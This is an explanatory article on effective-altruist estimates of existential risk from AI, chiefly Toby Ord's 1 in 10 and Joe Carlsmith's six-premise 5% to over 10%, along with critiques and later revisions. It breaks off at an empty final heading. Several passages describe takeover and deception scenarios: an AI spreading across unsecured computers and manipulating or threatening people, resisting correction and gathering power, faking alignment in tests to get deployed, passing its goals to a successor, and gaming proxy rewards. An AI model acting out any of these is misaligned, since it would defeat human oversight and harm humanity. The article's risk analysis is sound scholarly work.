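# Effective altruist and Open Philanthropy estimates of existential risk from AI

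## What the estimates measure

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Between 2020 and 2022, several of the best-known estimates of that risk came from people close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder associated with the movement and pays for work on global health, farm animal welfare and AI.

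Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford who helped start the effective altruism movement, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose objectives differ from those its makers intended) at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher by training, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In his report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he put the risk at about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and argued in a 2021 series of essays that AI could make this the most important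 century in history. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both moved to the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

Ord and Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of different events over different periods, so their numbers are not rival estimates of one quantity. Karnofsky's series was not mainly about the probability of catastrophe.

### Existential catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk of that happening. He divides such catastrophes into three kinds: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value.

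Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe, but he requires that most of it be gone and very little remain. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. But an existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a commentary from the research group Convergence Analysis, points to a passage where Ord counts even a world permanently frozen in its present state, provided that humanity could have done far better. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but an enormous loss.

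Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) gives three reasons not to define the term as extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so at most *premature* extinction could qualify. Second, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* might be harmless if worthy successors took its place. Third, the definition would exclude outcomes about as bad as extinction, such as a world permanently reduced to subsistence.

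Public discussion often uses the narrower sense. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" to mean the chance that AI kills everyone. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is much more pessimistic than Ord's similar number, because Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction and only ten years. His estimate for every kind of existential catastrophe from AI over a century would have to be at least as high, and probably a good deal higher.

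Permanent disempowerment is a state in which nearly all humans have lost control over the future and cannot regain it, even if they survive. Whether this is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much value the future can still contain. Carlsmith treats the disempowerment of humanity and the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe as separate steps in his argument, and he gives the second step 95%. The remaining 5% allows for AI systems that seize power but still make something good of the future. They might be conscious and flourishing, for instance, or share some human values. He gives little weight to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and act on it.

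### Three test cases

It is harder to tell which futures count toward Ord's figure than toward Carlsmith's, because Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) notes that Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control of the future, then mentions "other threats", namely people gradually handing more and more power to AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Ord does not say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it leaves them out, his total for AI ought to be higher.

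If AI systems ran everything and people lived long, comfortable lives with no say over what happened next, humanity would by definition be permanently disempowered. This would very probably be an existential catastrophe too, though the comfort makes some people hesitate to call it one. According to the entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, the judgment depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could regard a world where everyone lives like today's most privileged people as a dystopia if it ruled out something vastly better. Someone with more modest hopes for the future could disagree.

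If AI systems took control in ways their designers never intended, both Carlsmith's and Ord's estimates include this world. If people gradually gave up their power and no AI system ever sought power in an unintended way, Carlsmith's estimate excludes it, because that estimate requires misaligned power-seeking on a scale of, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. It is uncertain whether Ord's estimate includes this gradual loss of power.

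If humanity knowingly and freely chose to hand the future irrevocably to AI successors that share its values, humans would lose control permanently, but this would not be an existential catastrophe. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord explicitly includes any new moral agents that humans create in his definition of "humanity". Greaves agrees, so long as the successors have the intelligence and capacity for well-being that made humans matter, or at least go on to create beings who live well. Carlsmith has a further reason to exclude the case, since he is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose. He thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path if people choose it with full understanding.

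People could choose wrongly. One of Ord's examples of a dystopia that its own inhabitants want is a world where humans deliberately replace themselves with machines that, unknown to anyone, cannot feel. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would fall outside Carlsmith's estimate because the machines would not have seized power. It fits more naturally among the "dystopian scenarios" that Ord puts in a separate category of miscellaneous man-made risks, which he gives a combined chance of about 1 in 50.

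The last case is a dictator who uses obedient AI to police the world and make the regime unremovable. Greaves lists permanent, technologically enabled totalitarianism among the standard examples of existential catastrophe without extinction, and the case fits Ord's category of dystopias that some people enforce on the rest. Nearly all humans are disempowered here too, but by other humans, and Carlsmith's estimate excludes this. In a footnote, he sets aside scenarios in which AI "systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". The dictator's AI does what its operators want, so it isn't misaligned. Ord might have placed the case under unaligned AI, under the 1 in 50, or partly under each.

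Counting a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe raises two problems. Greaves observes that nobody living shortly after the takeover could be certain that it was permanent, so on some definitions nobody could be certain that a catastrophe had occurred. Carlsmith notes that if humanity's potential means the best future that remains open, a dictatorship may destroy none of it, because the dictator could always decide to set everyone free, however unlikely that is. One remedy is to measure the *expected* value of the future, weighing each possibility by its probability, but then merely learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Ord and Carlsmith both left the matter open. It hardly matters in practice for a firmly entrenched dictatorship, but it does mean that the estimates lack a precise definition of the event they cover.

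### Credences, conditions and deadlines

All of these numbers are credences, or degrees of belief stated as probabilities. There is no record of other civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. Ord asks readers not to take his numbers as "completely objective", and Carlsmith calls his own subjective and unstable. Carlsmith's later move from 5% to more than 10% reflected a change of mind. A forecaster's credences can be checked only across many predictions, by seeing whether things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This check is impossible for a single event that might end civilisation.

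A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a librarian wants to know how likely the nearby river is to flood her library this winter. She gives a 20% chance that the river bursts its banks. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the flood wall fails. If both happen, she puts the chance of water reaching the books at 60%. Multiplying gives the overall figure:

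0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%.

Out of 1,000 such winters, the river would burst its banks in 200, the wall would fail in 100 of those, and the library would flood in 60. The second probability in the calculation has to be the chance that the wall fails *given* a flood, which is 50%. If the wall fails only during floods, it fails in 10% of all winters, and using that figure instead would give an answer of 1.2%, five times too low. A burst pipe could also soak the books while the river stayed low, so 6% is a minimum for the chance of wet books. Carlsmith likewise calls his own estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could happen without every step of his argument being true.

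Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 allows for the possibility that nobody builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if somebody does, the chance of losing control of the future is about 1 in 5. The second figure is the relevant comparison for readers who are already confident that such AI is coming.

An estimate depends on its deadline, because more time means more chances for things to go wrong. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says that a later date would raise his estimate. Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, to about 2120. The point of no return has to fall within that period, but the worst effects could come later.

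| Source | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | About 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | None |
| Ord, 2020 | About 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | None |
| Ord to Wiblin and colleagues, 2020 | About 1 in 5 | Humanity loses control of its future, for the worse | Next 100 years | Someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity |
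| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | None |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | More than 10% | The same | 2070 | None |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | "Double-digit" | AI destroys the entire future of the human species | None given | None |
| Karnofsky to Wiblin, 2025 | Roughly 50% | Things go *well* | None given | Even if humanity stays reckless |

Carlsmith's 2025 figure comes from *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which sets no time limit on it and does not restrict it to power-seeking. His 2022 figure is more useful to compare with Ord's. The two are almost identical, but Carlsmith's is at least as high for half the time and probably a narrower class of events, so by 2022 he was the more pessimistic of the two.

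### Avoiding catastrophe and going well

Ord's estimates imply about a 50% chance that nobody builds AI more intelligent than humanity within the century, a 10% chance that somebody builds it and humanity loses control of its future, and about a 40% chance that it is built and humans stay in charge. More than half of the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore comes from the possibility that the technology is not built in that time, so the 90% is not the chance that AI goes well.

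Even those 40 might not be good. Some could include an AI-assisted dictatorship, depending on how Ord defined his categories, and others could include a terrible war from which civilisation recovers. Humanity might also keep its potential but never do much with it, which Convergence Analysis treats as a separate kind of failure from losing it.

When Carlsmith restates his argument in positive terms, he arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". That 95% includes futures in which misaligned AI does trillions of dollars of damage before people contain it, a government uses AI against its own citizens, or the catastrophe arrives in 2071, just after the period the estimate covers.

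An estimate of how likely things are to go well would need its own definition of success. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) offers a possible starting point in "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good happening, but neither Ord's 1 in 10 nor Carlsmith's 5% measures that chance. Karnofsky's 50% is the only figure in the table for things going well, and subtracting it from 100% does not give a probability of existential catastrophe. In the same interview with Wiblin, he worries about AI taking over, but also about AI so loyal that it puts psychopaths in charge, whether people will treat the new minds decently, and how living alongside them will affect human mental health.

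## Toby Ord's one in ten

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate comes from a table in *The Precipice*, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces. The table lists his best guess at the chance of each threat causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
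| Other man-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

The separate estimates add up to about 19%, a little over 1 in 6, which is expected because the figures are rounded and the risks overlap. Unaligned AI accounts for more than half of the total.

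Ord's estimates for natural risks are among his lowest because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of them. If they carried a 1% risk per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord agreed with Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for AI is so high partly because there is no such record to rule out a high rate of disaster. He added that new evidence could change his estimates for unprecedented risks the most.

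### How AI could take control

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, Ord starts from the claim that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their unique mental abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as people, could surpass those abilities. Humans would then need some other way to stay in charge.

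In *The Precipice*, Ord explains why he doubts it will be easy to build AI that obeys people or wants what they want, the obvious safeguard. When he wrote, one of the leading routes to AGI was deep reinforcement learning, in which developers train a neural network by rewarding it for success. Nobody knew how to express human values as a reward. An agent pursuing the wrong reward would have reason to resist correction, since a corrected version would no longer pursue it. It would also have reason to gather computing power, materials and human help, which are useful for almost any goal.

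Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that an AI could take power without robots, by spreading to millions of unsecured computers and paying, threatening or enticing people into acting for it. In the book, he imagines one building a criminal underworld until it has the power of a nation state. He points out that Stalin and Hitler also gained most of their power by manipulating other people. He doesn't predict that such an AI would kill everyone, because it might find humans too interesting to destroy. But they would exist to serve its goals, and Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe.

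Ord explains how an AI could take over and why it might try, but his argument doesn't imply a particular probability. He says readers of the book needn't feel compelled to accept his numbers.

### Where the number comes from

The 1 in 10 is the product of two figures that Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues in March 2020, the chance that people build AI more intelligent than humanity this century and the chance that they then lose control:

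0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 1 in 10.

He had more evidence for the 50%. It matched his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science), the typical view among AI experts, and surveys of the public. But Ord acknowledges in a footnote that the results of expert surveys depend heavily on wording. Researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061. A smaller group in the same survey, asked about every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance by 2138, which is outside Ord's hundred years.

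Ord based the 20% on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who were finding the problem extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. This is weak support for a precise number, partly because people who expect a problem to be easy seldom devote their careers to it. Ord also thought a reasonable starting point was somewhere between 5% and 95%, and argued against starting near zero and demanding proof of danger. With a 50% chance of arrival, that range gives a total risk of 2.5% to 47.5%, so 1 in 10 rests more on Ord's judgment than on any evidence he cites. He told Wiblin that 2% was "not all that different" from his own number and would call for much the same action.

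Arden Koehler, another interviewer, objected that 20% is a lot for a disaster that nobody wants and that people would bring on themselves. If the danger were obvious, surely nobody would switch the machine on. Ord partly agreed, but answered that the prospect of mutual destruction didn't stop countries from building nuclear weapons, and that some strategists even saw it as an advantage. He worried more that the arguments would remain uncertain. Some developers would then put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who thought it small would go ahead.

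Ord did not think ignorance alone was a reason for alarm. He said he would be much less concerned without the comparison to human intelligence and the argument that goal-driven agents have reasons to deceive people and take control.

Ord warns that each estimate in his table could easily be three times higher or lower, a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even this surprisingly confident and wondered whether the estimates could be off by a factor of ten to fifty. The AI estimate could be that far off only by being too high, because ten times 10% is already 100%.

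The estimates also assume that humanity responds to the dangers. If people mostly keep ignoring them, Ord thinks the total risk is about 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 6. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He expects near misses and unmistakable signs of the technology's power to make people take the dangers seriously. He prefers 1 in 6 as his main estimate because it's hard to define "business as usual". If the risk from AI also doubled, it would be about 1 in 5 over the century, but Ord gave the doubling only for the total.

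### Lower estimates and the replies to them

James Fodor, an effective altruist who reviewed Ord's book in 2020, thought the risk from AI was about 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. He split the route to catastrophe into four steps and gave rough numbers to illustrate how far he disagreed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own numbers for the same steps.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
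|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to usurp humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| The result is extinction or permanent domination | 10% | 99% |
| Product | 0.05% | About 1.2% |

Fodor and Ord agree on the chance that advanced AI will arrive. They disagree only about the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe, which Ord puts at 1 in 5 and Fodor at 1 in 1,000.

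Fodor doubted that intelligence brings power. He argued that Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions through political skill rather than exceptional intellect, and that a machine without a body would struggle to inspire the same fear and loyalty. Shah answered that people already deal with one another through laptop screens, and that the argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", because future AI might have more than any human of whatever ability it takes to dominate the world.

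Fodor's objection about motive was stronger. Ord's account of an AI that resists correction and gathers resources assumes that it maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough or act from habit. Shah conceded this but preferred a different argument, that researchers aim to build systems that optimise whatever objective people specify, and that if they fully succeeded, a badly specified objective would be disastrous. Fodor also thought that scientists would probably simulate a human brain before they built AGI by other means, and could then teach it values much as people teach children, but language models were developed instead.

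Fodor put the chance that an AI's rule would be permanent at 10%, arguing that its goals could change over time. Shah put it at 99%, because he thought an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity was very unlikely to change in a way that set people free. Substituting Shah's figure for this step alone raises Fodor's overall estimate about tenfold, to 0.5%.

Shah didn't regard 1.2% as his real estimate either. Fodor's steps describe a single AI that overpowers the world, but Shah expected many AI systems to exist at once. He gave a 10% chance that a large share of them would seek power and succeed in taking it together, which brought his total to about 8%, close to Ord's. His estimate rose because he considered a more plausible route to disaster. A low product of probabilities can therefore mean only that the chosen steps leave out the most likely route.

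Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%, ten to a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate. He had said on a podcast that his estimate had dropped by "an order of magnitude", which suggests that it was once around 1–10%. A questioner suggested that people convinced by the classic arguments should be near 10% and unconvinced people near 1%. Garfinkel thought this was reasonable, but added that the classic arguments might support a much higher number for someone who fully accepted them, and that Ord had weighed several views.

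This fits how Ord describes his estimate, as the average of a broad range of possible values. Someone who thought 1% and 19% were equally likely to be right would also say 10%. Garfinkel and Ord could therefore agree about how dangerous AI would be if the classic arguments were right, and differ only in how likely they think those arguments are to be right.

The disagreement may also be partly about which catastrophes count, because Ord uses "unaligned AI" loosely. MichaelA wonders whether, besides takeover and misuse, the term covers AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, AI that follows the values people think they hold rather than those they would endorse on reflection, and AI that does its job but destabilises something else, such as nuclear strategy. Ord's reasons mostly concern agents that seize control, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be "a lot less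 worried" about AI that wasn't like an agent.

Shah's own estimate of 1 in 10 assumed no AI safety work by longtermists, people who give priority to protecting future generations. Supposing that their work would halve the risk, he put his unconditional estimate at about 1 in 20, and only slightly higher if AGI arrives this century. Ord's comparable estimate is 1 in 5, so the two differed by a factor of four, although both had said "1 in 10" under different assumptions. Shah thought this gap was small given the uncertainty. He then added about four percentage points for the possibility of very sudden progress, which reduced the gap to roughly a factor of two.

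### What Ord has said since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord described three large changes in AI. One was that the leading systems were now language models rather than game-playing agents, which he thought had mixed effects. Language models aren't agents by default, so the scenario in his book doesn't directly apply to them. They have also read an enormous amount about human values, so the remaining problem is making them care about those values. But they need so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly.

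The other two changes were easier to judge. The race between companies had become more dangerous. As an example, Ord cited Microsoft's release of a chatbot that threatened users. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, and 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Ord called the overall picture "mixed". He gave no new estimates, explaining that he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed that much.

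80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, asked Ord in 2025 whether the 1 in 10 had gone up or down, and he said, "I'm not sure." He described the human-like training of language models and their lack of built-in agency as "real gifts" that nobody had planned for safety's sake. He weighed these against the AI race and evidence that companies would cut corners to win it.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He repeated the median in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium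 lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He argued that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He didn't replace his 1 in 10 estimate on any of these occasions.

### Updating the calculation

Ord's new dates fit awkwardly with his old calculation. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% on each side, so he now gives transformative AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving within a hundred years. What follows is an inference from his numbers, not a calculation he has published. If the chance of then losing control is still 20%, the total becomes:

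0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18%.

To keep the total at 10%, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11%.

The comparison isn't exact, because the 2020 condition was AI more intelligent than humanity, and AI could be transformative without being that intelligent. If the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity were 75%, for example, the total would be 15%. Either result is well within Ord's factor of three and would still round to 1 in 10 on the coarse scale he described in 2024.

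Some of his reasons do support a lower chance of losing control. Besides the "gifts" of language models, he thinks AI will probably improve itself gradually, with thousands of researchers and AI systems working together. He considers this somewhat safer than a single program rewriting itself overnight, because people can monitor the process and correct mistakes. Current models also reason in human language, so researchers can read much of their thinking. He also believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

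But developers can turn language models into agents, as Ord recognised in 2024, and that removes one of their safety advantages. He also told Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that even a temporary acceleration from AI improving AI would be dangerous in four ways. Capabilities could outrun safety research. A scheming model could pass its goals on to its successor. The first company to speed up could gain an overwhelming lead, and society could lose the smaller accidents that would otherwise warn it. His original estimate relied on near misses to make people act, so losing those warnings would especially undermine it.

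Ord's reasons justify some reduction from 20%, but they don't clearly justify cutting it almost in half. If "mixed" described the total risk, including the effect of AI arriving earlier, then he has lowered his estimate of the risk once such AI exists without saying so. If it described only the risk once such AI exists, his total should have risen. The 1 in 10 is therefore best cited as Ord's 2020 estimate, and his current estimate is probably somewhat higher.

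## Joe Carlsmith's six premises

While Ord multiplied two numbers to reach 1 in 10, Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. Readers who reject his total can therefore see which step they disagree with. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", because he hadn't worded the premises precisely enough for something like a prediction market.

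His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which combine three properties. The first is advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning: they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness: their model is good enough to work out the effects of getting more computing power or preventing people from switching them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An APS system needn't match people at everything, and Carlsmith admits that his definition includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone.

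### The six steps

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to premise 1, that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. He relied mainly on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy. For example, his colleague Ajeya Cotra had compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain, and in her model, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was more than 65%. The main reason to doubt such forecasts is that experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

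Carlsmith assigns 80% to premise 2, that people will have strong incentives to build these systems. Running a company, a laboratory or an election campaign takes planning and an understanding of how the world works, so an AI that lacked them would be much less useful. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, there is an incentive to build flammable tables, even if nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, developers might create planning agents only because the cheapest training methods produce them. One reason he gives for doubting the premise is that society might get the same work from collections of narrow tools, with one program proposing business plans, another predicting profits and a third checking the law. He also thinks people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

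Premise 3 holds that it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use. Like Ord, Carlsmith expects an AI with the wrong objective to have reasons to seek power. In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock boxes and ramps, though they were rewarded only for hiding or finding.

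Carlsmith sees two obstacles to giving an AI the right objective. First, developers often have to reward a measurable substitute for what they want. An AI rewarded for hitting targets along a boat-race course learned to circle the same targets instead of finishing. Second, even a perfect measure can produce the wrong motive. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the AI may learn to seek green arrows rather than exits, and nobody will notice until the arrow is somewhere else. A strategically aware system might also behave well in tests so that people will deploy it.

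He nevertheless gives premise 3 only a 40% probability. He thinks it would be very hard to build an AI that behaves well in every conceivable situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets. They can limit its abilities, monitor it and penalise any power-seeking they see in training. He also calls pretending to be aligned "a fairly specific behavior", since the AI would have to care about the long term, gain enough from deployment and escape detection.

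Premise 4 is that deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives it 65%, because somebody will probably use a dangerous system if it is useful enough. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and help people win elections in exchange for food, but they would seize power if that got them more food. It would be hard to keep them in the laboratory during a pandemic, and anyone who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. The main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents should come first and give people time to react. But more capable systems would be better at knowing when they would be caught, so accidents could become less frequent even if the systems were no safer.

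Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to premise 5, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The premise doesn't require a single AI to take over the world or progress to be sudden. He reasons that a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is in serious trouble, especially if nobody has solved the underlying technical problem. But disasters can provoke strong reactions. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. A power-seeking AI would also face opposition from other AI systems, and the factories and computing centres it needed would be hard to hide.

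Premise 6 is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it 95%, for the reasons described earlier, though he says he hadn't thought about it much.

### The total and its revision

Multiplying the six credences gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that don't require all six premises, such as a laboratory building an APS system out of curiosity or a system escaping before anyone chose to deploy it. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is only a weak check because he deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent.

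When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also had two broader doubts. The argument describes a very specific future, and such visions usually turn out wrong. And the friends and colleagues he discussed it with were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about AI, as he was. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but said this was difficult.

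In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new credences for the premises. Faster progress in AI might seem the obvious explanation, but it isn't enough. If premise 1 were certain and nothing else changed, the total would be 7.9%. If premise 2 were certain as well, it would be:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or 9.9%.

Even that falls just short of 10% unless he also counted the extra point or two for other scenarios.

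Carlsmith gave his own explanation in a 2023 essay about how people's beliefs should change as AI improves. His original numbers implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe once APS systems were possible. Soon after publishing them, he realised that he didn't expect to feel that safe when facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be "more than 8% scared." If he still gave premise 1 a 65% chance, a total above 10% would put the risk once such systems were possible above 15%, about twice the original 8%.

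This explains the revision but gives other people little reason to follow it, because Carlsmith was predicting his own fear. He acknowledges that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash merely because they will be frightened on the plane. He trusts his future self more in this case because he will have seen the technology by then, but he calls this a judgment call.

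Carlsmith's later figures don't show whether his estimate has changed again. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), he gave a chance of more than 10% that he would live to see AI permanently disempower humanity, so that figure covers his lifetime rather than the period up to 2070. His "double-digit" figure from 2025 could be anything from 10% to 99%. In the same 2025 post, he wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. This suggests he would now give premise 3 more than 40%, but he hasn't published a new number.

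### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a small number even when the conclusion is likely. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, their combined probability is 53%. A cautious forecaster who avoids extreme numbers and gives each step 75% will get only 18%. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

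Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, raised this objection and put the risk at 77% or more, using three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He argued that survival needs many things to go right, so an estimate should list the steps needed for survival rather than those needed for catastrophe. He also doubted that the world would get a useful warning from a system that did a trillion dollars of damage, because few systems would be strong enough to do that much damage and still weak enough for people to stop.

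Eli Lifland, a forecaster, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks people underestimate the danger when they ask how humanity might avoid one disaster after another, and that they should instead ask how it could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Stopping one dangerous AI doesn't prevent somebody from building another the next year. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

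Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible, but replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. Some events do require several steps, so counting premises can't settle the disagreement. Soares's total is much higher than Carlsmith's mainly because Soares expects alignment to be harder and people to respond worse, and he would need to defend those beliefs however he divided the argument. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he accepted the six steps and filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then moved to about 4% after deciding that he had set premise 4 too low.

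Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that chains of probabilities mislead people in the opposite direction. If the true value of each step is uncertain, a single low value is enough to make the whole risk low. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the risk is below 10% three times out of four. But the average is still 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The uncertainty Bates describes therefore makes it more likely that the risk is small, but doesn't by itself lower the overall probability of catastrophe.

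### Whether AI systems would seek power

Premises 3 to 5 depend on the claim that an AI with the wrong objectives would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), showing that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep many options open.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems don't justify the fear that AI will disempower humanity. The theorems do leave a gap, because the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal may be very different from the behaviour of a neural network that developers have trained, tested and corrected. Keeping options open is also much milder than taking control from everyone else.

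The objection does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument directly, because he cites Turner's work only in footnotes and treats the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim. But it leaves him without a proof of that link. He concedes that training might teach AI systems never to consider seizing power, even if they kept other bad objectives, and he says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. Turner's theorems can't settle whether bad objectives lead to power-seeking, but evidence about how trained systems behave could.

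Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called even that too high. He also doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all. Carlsmith replies that people who give very low estimates commit themselves to more than they realise. To be consistent, they should think there is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that their estimate will ever rise 10,000-fold. Someone at 0.00002% should therefore be almost sure that no future AI, however impressive, will ever raise their estimate to 0.2%.

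### The superforecasters' answers

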